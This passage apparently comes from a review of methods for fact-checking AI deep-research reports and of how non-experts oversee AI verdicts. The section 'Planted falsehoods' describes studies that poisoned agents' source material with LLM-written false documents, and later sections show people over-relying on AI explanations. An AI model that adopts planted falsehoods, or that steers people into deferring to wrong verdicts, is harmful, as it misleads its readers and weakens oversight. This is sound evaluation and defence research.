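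The paper doesn't give the number of claims at each setting, but the percentages fit very small samples. For GPT-5.4, 78.6% could be 11 out of 14, with a 95% range of 52% to 92%, and 16.7% could be 20 out of 120, with a range of 11% to 24%. A drop that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Claude's scores could come from counts as small as 4 out of 5 and 11 out of 19. Those are too few claims to show much on their own, although its scores did decline fairly steadily in between.

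Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload. Another possibility is that a model makes simple claims when limited to two searches and tries harder ones when allowed 150, which would explain part of the decline. Comparing the same claims at each search limit would help settle this.

### Why citations fail

A system may cite a page that it never read in full. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) found that citations were unfaithful to the source 6.4% of the time when models had read only the short extracts shown in search results, and 2.3% of the time when they had opened the cited page. The models chose when to open a page, so harder questions could explain some of the difference.

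The same study found that citation checks can catch some outdated answers. On one set of questions, 27 of 33 citations attached to out-of-date answers were unfaithful, compared with 6 of 694 for current answers.

A system can read the right page and still lose track of it. In many deep research systems, some AI agents search and take notes, and another, the "orchestrator", assembles the report. Hirsch and colleagues used 20 research questions to trace errors in three open-source systems back through this chain. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit.

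In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports began with the orchestrator. Only about 31% of all errors were hallucinations, meaning the agent wrote something its own material didn't support. In the rest, the material contained the information, but the agent dropped the citation, gave an incomplete one or relied on notes that had none. In TrajectoryKit, which ran on a much smaller model, 95% of the errors were hallucinations. Its orchestrator repeatedly invented a precise statistic and cited a source that didn't contain it.

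A low recall score can therefore mean careless citation or many made-up claims, and a reader of the finished report can't always tell which. An exact figure that doesn't appear in the cited source is especially suspect. The automatic labels behind these results matched human labels on 76% of 50 test sentences, so the shares are approximate.

Hirsch and colleagues also tried to improve AI-Q's citations by telling its orchestrator not to use information without a citation. On a larger set of 50 questions, recall rose from 64.5% to 69.6% and precision from 87.6% to 91.0%. Each figure has a standard error of two to four points, so the improvement is promising but uncertain.

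### Conclusions that go further than their sources

Some claims pass a citation check and are still stronger than the evidence. Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call this smoothing in *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*. A smoothed claim is a conclusion drawn from several sources that some of the evidence supports, but the sources as a whole justify only a weaker or narrower one. One report in their study advised that AI systems should protect what they have learned with soft constraints and never freeze it permanently, even though the report's own sources included evidence that freezing works.

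To measure smoothing, the team extracted each report's main conclusions and had one AI agent search all the cited documents for supporting evidence. Another agent searched them for exceptions, limits and contrary findings. A judge then compared each conclusion with the combined evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more meant the conclusion was materially misleading.

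All seven systems had a problem. On questions from *ResearcherBench*, 27% of conclusions from OpenAI's GPT Sol 5.6 scored 3 or more, compared with 52% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 93% for Gemini Deep Research. When two people scored 73 claims, they gave the same score 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. That person agreed with only 62% of the judge's scores of 3 or more. The true shares may therefore be lower, unless the judge also missed many smoothed claims, but errors by the judge would not easily explain such a wide gap between Sol and Gemini.

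One cause seems to be that the systems seldom open the sources they cite. GPT Luna 5.6 opened 19% of the documents it cited and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. When Singha Roy and colleagues gave both models the full documents and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, the share of materially smoothed claims fell from 29% to 12% for Luna and from 61% to 25% for Sonnet. Either change alone had a smaller effect.

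An evaluator can do the same two searches by hand. For each conclusion on which the report's recommendation depends, the evaluator reads all the sources behind it, first for support and then for exceptions, such as a caveat in the limitations section or a subgroup in which the result disappeared. This would take too long for every claim. Wording is a quicker clue, since phrases such as "definitively proves" and "the best approach" often appeared in smoothed claims.

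### When the source itself is the problem

Support makes a claim more likely to be true. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* found that claims supported by the pages a system had retrieved scored higher for factuality than unsupported claims. But a source can be wrong, and a single misleading document can lead a research system to a false conclusion, a danger that *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) examines. A source can also be out of date, like the 2011 study of ADHD medications. While the page is open, the evaluator should note its date and publisher, which will help in deciding whether to look for other evidence.

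Selective sourcing is harder to notice, since every citation may be correct. DeepTRACE included 168 questions on debated topics, many phrased to favour one side, such as "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" Between 55% and 95% of the answers from the deep research systems presented only one side. An evaluator could confirm that every citation in such an answer fully supports its claim and still never see the evidence that alternative energy can replace fossil fuels.

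## Checking a claim against evidence the answer did not cite

A citation check can't show whether every claim in a report is accurate. Ten of Report A's 40 claims have no citation, others cite pages that the evaluator couldn't open, and a claim that matches its source may still be out of date. For these claims, the evaluator has to look for evidence that the report doesn't cite.

Claims with no citation are a good place to start. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, published in September 2026, compared claims from four chatbots with the pages each chatbot cited or retrieved. At least 15% to 20% of the claims matched none of those pages, so they probably came from the chatbots' training. In ChatGPT's answers, an LLM judge gave such claims an average factuality score of 2.84 out of 5, compared with 3.47 for claims supported by the citation next to them. These scores are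 rough, since LLM judges in the same study came within one point of human annotators only 67% to 77% of the time when scoring whole answers.

A claim without a citation may still have evidence behind it. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims matched a page that the chatbot had retrieved but never cited. In ChatGPT's answers, these claims scored 3.33, nearly as high as the cited ones. An evaluator who has the system's logs should look through the retrieved pages before starting a new search.

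### SAFE: search, then judge from snippets

Many automatic checkers follow the design of SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024). SAFE uses a language model to carry out these steps:

1. Split the answer into short facts.
2. Rewrite each fact so that it makes sense alone.
3. Drop facts that are irrelevant to the question.
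4. Write a Google query for each remaining fact and collect the results, repeating this five times by default.
5. Decide whether the results support the fact.

The model judges from snippets, the few lines of text that a search engine shows for each result, without reading the full pages. This is quick, but a snippet can leave out a condition. In the invented study of congestion charges, a snippet might include "fell by 15%" but omit "in the first year".

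Wei and colleagues compared SAFE, then running on GPT-3.5, with crowd workers who had labelled 16,011 facts for an earlier project. SAFE agreed with the workers on 72% of the facts. The team then examined 100 of the disagreements. According to The Decoder, SAFE was right in 76 of them and the workers in 19, and SAFE cost $0.19 per answer, compared with $4 for the workers.

Researchers settled those 100 disagreements with full internet access, which probably favoured SAFE. Song and colleagues note that the facts came from the biographies in *FActScore*, whose crowd workers had to use preset Wikipedia pages. If a worker correctly found that a fact was not on the page, but it appeared elsewhere on the web, the researchers would have sided with SAFE. The SAFE paper called the system's performance "superhuman". Gary Marcus, an AI researcher, objected that this might only mean better than an underpaid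 crowd worker, VentureBeat reported.

Even if SAFE was correct every time it agreed with the workers, it would have been right about 93% of the time (the 72% of verdicts they shared, plus 76% of the remaining 28%). In a later test, reported in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators with full web access checked 786 facts from biographies, and SAFE matched their majority verdict only 84.5% of the time. SAFE took almost half an hour and cost $0.49 per answer.

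Zhao and colleagues' own method, BAFE, agreed with the annotators more often than SAFE did (89.3%) and searched less. BAFE checks each fact against a Wikipedia page and runs a single Google search only if that page doesn't support the fact. They found that SAFE's repeated searches often returned the same results, and that snippets taken out of context could mislead the model.

Evaluators also need to be careful with the label "unsupported". VeriScore runs one search per claim. When Song and colleagues developed it, they had people judge 320 claims against up to ten search results each. The results supported 176 claims and contradicted nine. For 128 claims, at least one part had no evidence either way, and for the other seven the results conflicted. VeriScore combines the last three groups under "unsupported". An evaluator who counted all 144 of those claims as errors would report an error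 rate of 45%, although the search results contradicted fewer than 3% of the claims.

### A factuality score that can reward length

Wei and colleagues combined SAFE's verdicts into a score called F1@K, which VeriScore later adopted. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P (precision) is the share of facts marked as supported and R is the number of supported facts divided by K, capped at 1. R stands in for recall because nobody can list every fact that belongs in a long answer, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which also uses the score, points out. R therefore measures only how close the answer comes to containing K supported facts, whatever they are about.

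Suppose that a checker marks 32 of Report A's 40 claims as supported, and 48 of Report B's 80. The winner then depends on K:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 60% |
| Unsupported claims | 8 | 32 |
| F1@K with K = 32 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| F1@K with K = 64 | 0.62 | 0.67 |

With K = 32, both reports contain enough supported claims for full recall, so A scores higher because it is more precise. With K = 64, A's recall is only 50% and B's is 75%, so B scores higher despite its 32 unsupported claims. B takes the lead once K reaches 46. According to DailyAI, Wei and colleagues used K = 64, the median, and K = 178, the maximum. B would score higher at either value.

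Longer answers tend to have a smaller share of supported facts. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were supported at about 100 words and 90.5% at 500 words. The main reason seems to be that the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. Early mistakes didn't cause the decline. When the team put an error in the first sentence, the rest of the biography was just as accurate.

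F1@K can still help if readers need a certain amount of information, but the evaluator should choose K before seeing the answers and check whether a different K would change the ranking.

### Reading whole documents

Biographies are easy to check because a single sentence on a web page often settles a fact. The evidence for a claim in a research report may instead be spread across several papers. Huang and colleagues built a checker called DeepFact-Eval for such claims. It works in five steps:

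1. Read the whole report to establish what the claim means in context.
2. Write several different search queries to cover the relevant literature.
3. Retrieve documents through Google and summarise each one.
4. Write follow-up questions about each document and search its text for details missing from the summary.
5. Give a verdict with an explanation, or return to step 2 if the evidence is insufficient and the budget allows another round.

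The follow-up questions are the main difference from SAFE. A checker testing the claim that ADHD medications don't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events might find a summary of the 2024 study that mentions only a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. Follow-up questions could establish how long the study followed its patients and which conditions it counted. Without those details, the checker could wrongly conclude that the 2024 study refutes the 2011 one.

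Huang and colleagues compared several checkers on 621 claims from 15 research reports. They had deliberately falsified 120 of the claims, and they found 27.0% of the other 501 unsupported. That leaves about 366 supported claims, so a program that always answered "supported" would be right 59% of the time. The checkers' raw accuracy figures are hard to interpret without this baseline.

The table shows the published results converted into verdicts per 100 claims, assuming that 61 of the 100 are supported. That number fits the published precision and recall slightly better than 59. All the checkers use GPT-4.1 unless the table lists another model.

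| Checker | Accuracy | Supported claims approved (of 61) | Unsupported claims approved (of 39) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 23 | 9 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 31 | 15 |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 25 | 8 |
| FIRE | 58.5% | 36 | 16 |
| Always "supported" | 59–61% | 61 | 39 |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | 60 | 30 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 54 | 9 |
| DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 87.2% | 56 | 8 |

The first four checkers judge from snippets, and all of them did slightly worse than always answering "supported" would have. Their approvals were still somewhat informative. SAFE approved 33 claims in 100, and 25 of these were supported, a higher share than in the test as a whole. It rejected the other 67, but 36 of those were also supported, so a rejection was slightly more likely to be wrong than right. Huang and colleagues explain that snippet checkers often answer "unsupported" when their search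 fails.

GPT-Researcher, a general research agent adapted for checking, made the opposite mistake. It approved about 90 claims in 100, including 30 of the 39 unsupported ones, because it tended to accept documents on the right topic even when the details didn't match. It rejected only about ten claims, but nearly all of those rejections were correct. (SmolAgents, another general agent, had a similar accuracy of 68.8%, but its published precision and recall don't fit that figure.)

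When a snippet checker rejects a claim, someone therefore still has to look for evidence. A rejection from an agent like GPT-Researcher is a strong sign of a problem, but its approval is very weak evidence that the claim is correct.

With a larger search budget, GPT-Researcher's cost rose from $0.18 to $0.28 per claim, but its accuracy fell slightly, to 68.3%. DeepFact-Eval's advantage therefore seems to come from how it reads documents rather than how much it searches. The comparison may overstate that advantage, because experts revised the test's labels after reviewing DeepFact-Eval's own verdicts. The test also contained more doubtful claims than an ordinary report would.

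The version with GPT-4.1 cost about $1.16 per claim. Checking all of Report A would cost $46, and a report with 400 claims would cost $464. A cheaper version checks ten related claims together for $0.21 per claim, with an accuracy of 76.3%. An evaluator on a budget could run the cheaper version on the whole report, then use the full version only for the claims it rejects and those the main conclusion depends on.

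### Right, wrong or unknown

A checker that searches for its own evidence can check cited and uncited claims in the same way. *DeepResearchEval* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that divides a report into parts and extracts statements about numbers, dates, events, people and the like. For each statement, an agent running on GPT-5 mini searches the web and answers "right", "wrong" or, if it finds too little evidence to decide, "unknown".

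The team used this checker on 900 reports, 100 from each of nine systems, most of them collected in August and September 2025. Four of the results show why the third label is useful:

| System | Statements per report | Right | Wrong | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | 57.9 | 82.3% | 3.9% | 13.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.0 | 76.6% | 4.8% | 18.6% |
| DeepSeek | 25.1 | 76.4% | 7.2% | 16.3% |
| Perplexity | 61.3 | 58.9% | 14.8% | 26.2% |

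Unknown statements outnumbered wrong ones for all nine systems. With only two labels, Gemini and DeepSeek would look equally reliable, but a larger share of DeepSeek's statements were wrong. DeepSeek still had the fewest wrong statements per report (1.8, compared with 4.2 for Gemini), but only because its reports were short.

The checker's verdicts are only moderately reliable. Wang and colleagues had four experts label 80 statements, and the checker's verdicts matched their labels 73% of the time when "wrong" and "unknown" counted as the same answer. An expert using GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 disputed statements and agreed with the checker on 70% of them. With so few statements, the 95% range is 48% to 85%. Using GPT-5.2 may also have biased the expert toward the checker, which runs on another OpenAI model.

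People who check claims by hand can adopt the rules that Wu and colleagues wrote for the model that checks claims in *CompareDR*. The model judges the citation and the fact separately, and it can't count search snippets, the report's text or its own memory as evidence. Under these rules, the price of Ansys in *Deep FinResearch Bench* would fail the citation check but pass the fact check.

### Sources that disagree

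Open conflicts between search results may be uncommon for everyday claims. They affected only seven of the 320 claims that Song and colleagues' annotators judged. Research questions probably produce more conflicts, because studies of the same subject often use different methods.

Many of these conflicts disappear on closer reading. Wu and colleagues tell their model that results obtained under different conditions don't necessarily contradict each other. A non-expert can check whether the conditions differed by writing down whom or what each study examined, when, for how long and what it measured. For the two ADHD studies, the evaluator would see from these notes that the report's claim needs a qualification, without having to decide which study is better.

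If two studies really addressed the same question and got different answers, the evaluator can look for a recent review article or a statement from a professional body that discusses both. Counting the studies on each side is less reliable, because one large, careful study can outweigh several weak ones, and a non-expert may not be able to tell which is which. When no review settles the matter, the right verdict is "disputed". The evaluator can still check whether the report mentions the dispute, since presenting one side as settled is a fault whichever side turns out to be right.

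### Many articles, one source

Agreement between sources can be misleading too, since several articles may repeat the same press release. Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for near-identical text and matched 18.9% of them to an article from another outlet. The true share of copied stories is probably higher, because the sample left out many articles and the program couldn't detect copies reworded by a language model.

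Language models can mistake such copies for independent evidence. The researchers wrote 80 false claims about invented people and asked four models whether each claim was true. Phi4, a small open model, accepted 21% of the false claims when given one supporting news report and 90% when given three identical reprints from different outlets. Adding a note that all the reprints came from one wire story made no significant difference.

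Reprints had less effect on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It accepted 64% of the falsehoods with one report and 76% with three reprints, a difference that could be due to chance. With the note, it accepted none. But it accepted every falsehood when the three reports used different wording, and it still accepted 36% with a note that these were rewrites of a single story.

The models had no other evidence about the invented people, and they accepted true claims about them at nearly the same rates. The results therefore show that an evaluator shouldn't assume a model will discount copies, but not how often a checker would be fooled about a real person or event. In a further test with claims inserted into real articles, Metales and colleagues showed phi4 only one report from each group of copies. It then accepted 9% of copied falsehoods, down from between 57% and 67%, while its acceptance of true claims fell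 by only 2.4 percentage points.

A non-expert can do something similar by tracing each source back to its evidence. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) defines a source's "evidence root" as the place its support originally comes from, and requires at least two different roots before a claim counts as independently confirmed. An analysis that includes its own verification adds a new root, but a paraphrase of another article or a second analysis of the same dataset by the same organisation does not.

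If ten newspapers report that congestion charges cut traffic by 15%, but all ten rely on the invented study of three cities, they count as one independent source. Traffic counts published by a fourth city would be a second. News agency credits, identical quotations and links to the same press release can be signs of a shared source, and a checker can spot them without knowing transport policy. Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, advises people to look beyond chatbots for credible primary sources to compare.

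However, tracing roots would not expose several outlets that agreed to publish the same false claim and each wrote their own article. Metales and colleagues found no solution to this problem.

### Planted falsehoods

A false document can mislead a research system even if it appears in only one place. The July 2026 study *Is Deep Research Reliable?* tested two open-source research systems, each running on three models, on 100 research tasks. For each task, the researchers chose a false conclusion, had a language model write documents that supported it, and added those documents to the material available to the systems.

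None of the reports reached the false conclusions without the planted documents, but an average of 54.7% did with one planted document and 61.0% with three. Adding more had no further effect. Gemini Deep Research, which received the documents as local files and could also search the web, adopted the false conclusion in 27% of reports with one document and 54% with three.

These percentages show what happened when a system had a relevant false document within easy reach. Systems probably come across such documents much less often on the open web.

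The document's appearance also made a difference. With three planted documents per task, the open-source systems adopted 61.0% of the false conclusions in documents written like academic papers and 37.5% of those in documents written like social media posts. The supposed authority of the institution mattered less. The adoption rate was 61.0% for the most prestigious institutions and 46.2% for the least. The same features could easily impress a reader from outside the field.

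Five language models with web search had each classified all of these documents as misleading when they examined each one alone. The researchers had revised any document that a model failed to flag and kept only those that all five flagged, so this result doesn't show that the models would catch every planted document. But the five included all three models that ran the open-source research systems, and those systems still adopted many of the false conclusions. A model can apparently identify a false document when asked about it directly and still rely on it while writing a report.

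Checking the finished report helped, but not reliably. When another agent verified and corrected one system's reports claim by claim, the share with the false conclusion fell from 60–76% to 20–58%, depending on the model. This agent searched the same contaminated material as the original system, so it could find the false document again and treat it as confirmation.

If the main conclusion depends on a single document, a non-expert evaluator can look for the paper on the journal's own website, the institution in an official directory or the clinical trial in a public register. They can also give the document to a separate AI tool and ask only whether independent sources confirm its central claim. However professional the document looks, the claim should stay marked as unconfirmed until the evaluator finds a second, independent source.

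### Questions the literature doesn't answer

Sometimes the evaluator searches carefully and finds nothing, perhaps because nobody has studied the question or because the search used the wrong terms. A better checker can reduce the second problem but not the first. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that DeepFact-Eval can only compare claims with existing literature and can't run an experiment to fill a gap.

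Language models tend to exaggerate how closely earlier work matches a question, which hides such gaps. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) describes a test in which six AI systems received a set of papers and reported how close those papers came to answering open research questions. Independent checks rejected 26 of the 38 claims that a paper was a near match. The sample is small, and the 95% range for the error rate runs from 38% to 100%. When the systems checked their own claims, they caught 21 of the 26 errors but also rejected three of the 12 correct claims.

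These exaggerations can be hard to notice because the answer may still be right about the main point. In the study's wider results, 58% to 90% of the errors, depending on the system, appeared in answers that admitted the question was open. A reader could accept that admission and still wrongly believe that earlier researchers had nearly answered the question.

A non-expert can open the paper that the report presents as the closest match and check whether it addresses the same question. If the report is about the effects of ADHD medication after 20 years and the paper has only two years of follow-up data, the paper doesn't answer the question, even if every number quoted from it is correct.

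The evaluator should also consider whether a missing record would be surprising. Laws, court judgments and company registrations normally appear in official databases, so a regulation that is absent from the relevant database probably doesn't exist. But no database lists every effect of congestion charges on small shops, so failing to find a study of one is almost no evidence that the effect isn't real. In that case, the evaluator should mark the claim "unknown" and record the search terms, the databases and the date, so that someone else can extend the search. A report that answers such a question confidently needs to show the basis for its answer.

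## Helping non-expert raters check facts without making them defer to the AI

An automatic checker can gather evidence faster than a person, but its verdicts are often wrong, and a non-expert may accept the wrong ones, which is called over-reliance. Under-reliance is rejecting a verdict that is right. Asking people to check facts with AI help only makes sense if a person and the AI together do better than the AI alone.

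*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two did alone. (The most recent experiments in the review, from 2022–23, showed no clear effect either way.) When the AI was better at the task than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

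*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's Gemini chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers labelled each sentence accurate or inaccurate, and their majority label served as the answer key. The team then recruited 475 people through Prolific, a website for paid study participants, without selecting for fact-checking skill. These raters searched the web and checked about 25 sentences an hour.

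Individual raters matched the answer key 75.1% of the time. Each sentence had five or six ratings on average, and the majority vote was right 80.6% of the time. If five raters with the same individual accuracy had made mistakes independently, their majority vote would have been right about 90% of the time, so these raters must often have misjudged the same sentences.

The AI checker, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, scored 87.7%. It checks claims by web search, much as SAFE does, and its output includes selected quotations, its reasoning and a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on each sentence and discarded badly formatted outputs, which left about 33. The most common verdict became the final one, and the checker's confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with it:

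c = runs giving the majority verdict / all valid runs

If 20 of 33 runs call a sentence accurate, the confidence is 61%. With only two possible verdicts, it can't fall below 50%. Confidence measures consistency, so a checker that makes the same mistake in every run would have 100% confidence. On these sentences, though, confidence tracked accuracy fairly well.

The researchers set a threshold of 62%, and people's majority vote replaced the AI's verdict on any sentence at or below it. There were 280 such sentences, or 14.6% of the total. The AI was right on 60.5% of them and people on 71.3%. On the remaining sentences, the AI was right about 92.4% of the time, so the combined accuracy was:

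0.146 × 71.3% + 0.854 × 92.4% = 89.3%

The gain over the AI alone is the share of cases sent to people multiplied by their advantage on those cases. Here that is 14.6% of 10.8 points, or 1.6 points. The team chose the threshold using the same 1,918 sentences it used to report the result, which probably inflates the figure a little, but a range of other thresholds also beat the AI.

When raters could see evidence the AI had found, their majority vote on the 280 sentences was right 84.5% of the time, and the combined accuracy rose to 91.3%. That still leaves about 170 errors, roughly 125 of them in sentences that no person checked, because the AI was confident.

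### Evidence without a verdict

To find out what kind of help worked best, Jain and colleagues showed ten separate groups of raters different amounts of the AI's output. One group saw none of it, and others saw combinations of search results, selected quotations, reasoning, verdicts and confidence scores. The table shows how often individual raters in three of the groups were right about the 280 doubtful sentences.

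| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI output | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% is calculated from the other two figures in its row and the AI's accuracy on these sentences.)

Verdicts helped raters most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. The AI was wrong on about 40% of these sentences, so the gains and losses nearly cancelled out. Quotations did no harm when the AI was wrong, perhaps because it had sometimes found a good page but misread it, and a rater who saw only the page could still reach the right conclusion.

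Raters over-relied on the AI's verdicts even though every screen with AI output carried a warning that it could be misleading. Showing a confidence score beside the full output didn't prevent this either. In a further test, the team offered raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay for reaching 80% accuracy, but over-reliance was no lower. With every form of AI help, raters also took longer per sentence than they did without it.

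The evidence that showing verdicts does harm is stronger than the evidence that showing quotations helps. The harm from verdicts and reasoning was very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). The benefit of quotations had a p-value of 0.023, but the team compared nine kinds of help with the same unassisted group. Even if none of them worked, there would be roughly a one-in-five chance of at least one result that strong. When both groups could earn a bonus, the advantage of quotations shrank to 3.5 points and was no longer statistically significant.

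### The effect of practice

Practice may also explain part of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3%. The 89.3% came from the first round, and some of the raters who later produced the 91.3% had taken part in the earlier experiments.

Jain and colleagues later retested the same pool of raters, many of whom had gained experience, some of it on other teams' fact-checking projects. Without AI help, individual raters were now right 82.7% of the time across all sentences, up from 75.1%. Sending the doubtful sentences to them gave a combined accuracy of 90.3% without AI help and 90.5% with quotations, which is no real difference. Showing them the AI's full output, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

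Experienced raters had probably learned to find on their own the information that the quotations gave beginners. An evaluator who plans to use the same raters repeatedly may therefore gain as much from letting them practise as from building them an assistant.

### Research that strengthened wrong answers

The sentences in the DeepMind study came from everyday conversations. One example states that phosphorus and nitrogen act as fertilizers for algae, which most people could confirm with a quick search. Recchia and colleagues chose much harder material: contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language with a strict grammar.

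In one study, 106 freelancers in Britain each answered 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. For each question, participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and revised their estimates. Finally, they spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

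GPT-4 answered 36 of the 48 questions correctly (75%). Final accuracy was 74% for participants without the suggestions and 73% for those with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Someone who accepted every GPT-4 answer without doing any research would have scored slightly higher than either group. Participants therefore rejected at least as many correct answers as they caught mistakes.

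Participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose when they saw it and again after their research, even when the answer was wrong. It rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was somewhat informative. But participants' comments suggest that many treated the answer as confirmed when they found nothing to contradict it. One who could not resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

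When a non-expert finds no contradiction in an answer, that is only weak evidence that the answer is right. Suppose, hypothetically, that an AI answer has a 75% chance of being right. A specialist would recognise a contradiction in 80% of wrong answers, and a non-expert in only 20%. Each would also see a false contradiction in 5% of right answers. The chance that the answer is right then rises to 93% if the specialist finds no contradiction, but only to 78% if the non-expert finds none.

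Recchia and colleagues attribute the results to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that fits an existing belief. That is plausible, but everyone in the study saw GPT-4's answer before doing any research. Without a group that did the research first, it is hard to separate the effect of seeing the answer from the effect of difficult sources. The research suggestions were also mediocre. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, specialists thought only 39% of the suggestions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

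The extended version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), describes an earlier experiment in which 192 people each discussed four questions with a language model. They were right 69% of the time, compared with 75% for the model alone. A group that first read AI-written arguments for both answers deferred to the model less and reached 73%.

### Sandwiching, and how deference can pass for oversight

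These experiments are called sandwiching experiments, a type the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which an AI model's ability is sandwiched between that of typical people and that of experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable results from the model without expert help, and experts mark the results only at the end. In one of Cotra's examples, people without medical training try to get a language model to give only sound medical advice, and may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature.

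The DeepMind study has the same structure. Sophie Bridgers, one of its two lead authors, said in a talk called *Scalable Oversight* that the raters were worse at checking facts than the AI, and that the AI was worse than expert fact-checkers.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports encouraging results from an early sandwiching experiment. People could chat with an unreliable AI assistant while answering 100 multiple-choice questions. One group answered exam questions on specialised subjects. The other answered questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with five minutes per question, which was too little time to read the story. An existing answer key replaced the experts. With the assistant's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone on both tasks, and up to 36 points higher than they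 did unaided.

The results come from only four people per task. The researchers started with five, but excluded one from each group who did far better than the others without help and also beat the model.

Bowman and colleagues suggested that people did well partly because they cross-examined the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found little sign of this on the exam questions. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly, and they did best when they sent none. Hard questions may have led to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless. But it fits a simpler strategy, in which people answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

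That strategy can beat both the person and the model. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of a set of four-choice questions and guesses the others, for a score of 55%. The model scores 65%, and does equally well on the questions the person knows and those they don't. If the person copies the model whenever they don't know the answer, the result is:

40% + 60% × 65% = 79%

The combined score is well above what the person or the AI scores alone, even though the person hasn't caught a single mistake on an unfamiliar topic. A non-expert judging a specialist report knows few of the answers in advance, so the same strategy would mean accepting nearly everything the AI said.

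The reanalysis found no such pattern in the story questions. Participants could not have known those answers beforehand, so they had to get the information from the model. This half of the experiment is more relevant to a non-expert who has to find evidence in an unfamiliar document.

### Explanations and sources

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether AI explanations encourage people to defer to the AI. At CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 members of the public to judge AI-generated answers about three news articles on threatened species. The answers covered points such as where a study took place and what it found. About 30% of the answers were wrong because the researchers had asked a language model for plausible errors.

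One group could read the whole article, another saw the three paragraphs most relevant to the answer, and the third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The last two columns below are calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance rates, assuming that exactly 70% of the answers were right.

| What people saw | Time per answer | Accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
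|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% |

The three groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy, but people who saw explanations accepted about 60% of the errors. Overall accuracy doesn't show this because most of the answers were right, so people could score well by accepting nearly everything. If only 5% of the answers had been wrong, the explanation group would have scored about 95% and the article group about 90%. Evaluators testing an assistant should look separately at the cases where the AI is wrong.

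The experiment was a harsh test of explanations. The researchers had instructed the model to justify each answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected. But they told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. The model's task was similar to defending its own claim, which people often ask chatbots to do.

The three paragraphs were a good compromise for simple facts. When answers combined information from several parts of the article, people seemed to do better with the full text than with the three paragraphs, though the difference was not statistically significant. Many claims in research reports combine information this way, so raters need access to the whole source.

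Explanations did less damage in an experiment at the University of Copenhagen. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 non-experts eight claims from fact-checking websites, each with an AI verdict and a certainty score. Participants could open two documents containing the evidence in the same window, and some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty. Participants could either use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

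In the Copenhagen experiment, participants used 73% of the AI's correct verdicts and 36% of its incorrect ones, and explanations did not significantly change this. The explanations quoted specific passages, and participants could open the documents to check them. In the Australian experiment, people with an explanation had nothing to compare it with. Participants in Copenhagen could also decline a verdict more easily, because they could ask for more research without deciding that the AI was wrong.

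Explanations reduced how much people read. Without one, 83% of people opened all the documents, compared with 55% to 57% of those who had one. Even the lower figures are high compared with earlier studies, where Warren and colleagues note that only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. Putting the evidence beside the claim may matter more than the wording of the explanation.

Many participants complained that the researchers had removed the names of the sources. Some used the writing style or the presence of statistics to guess which documents were reliable. Both are poor guides, so an evaluator should show raters who published each source and when.

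### A gain of 0.4 points

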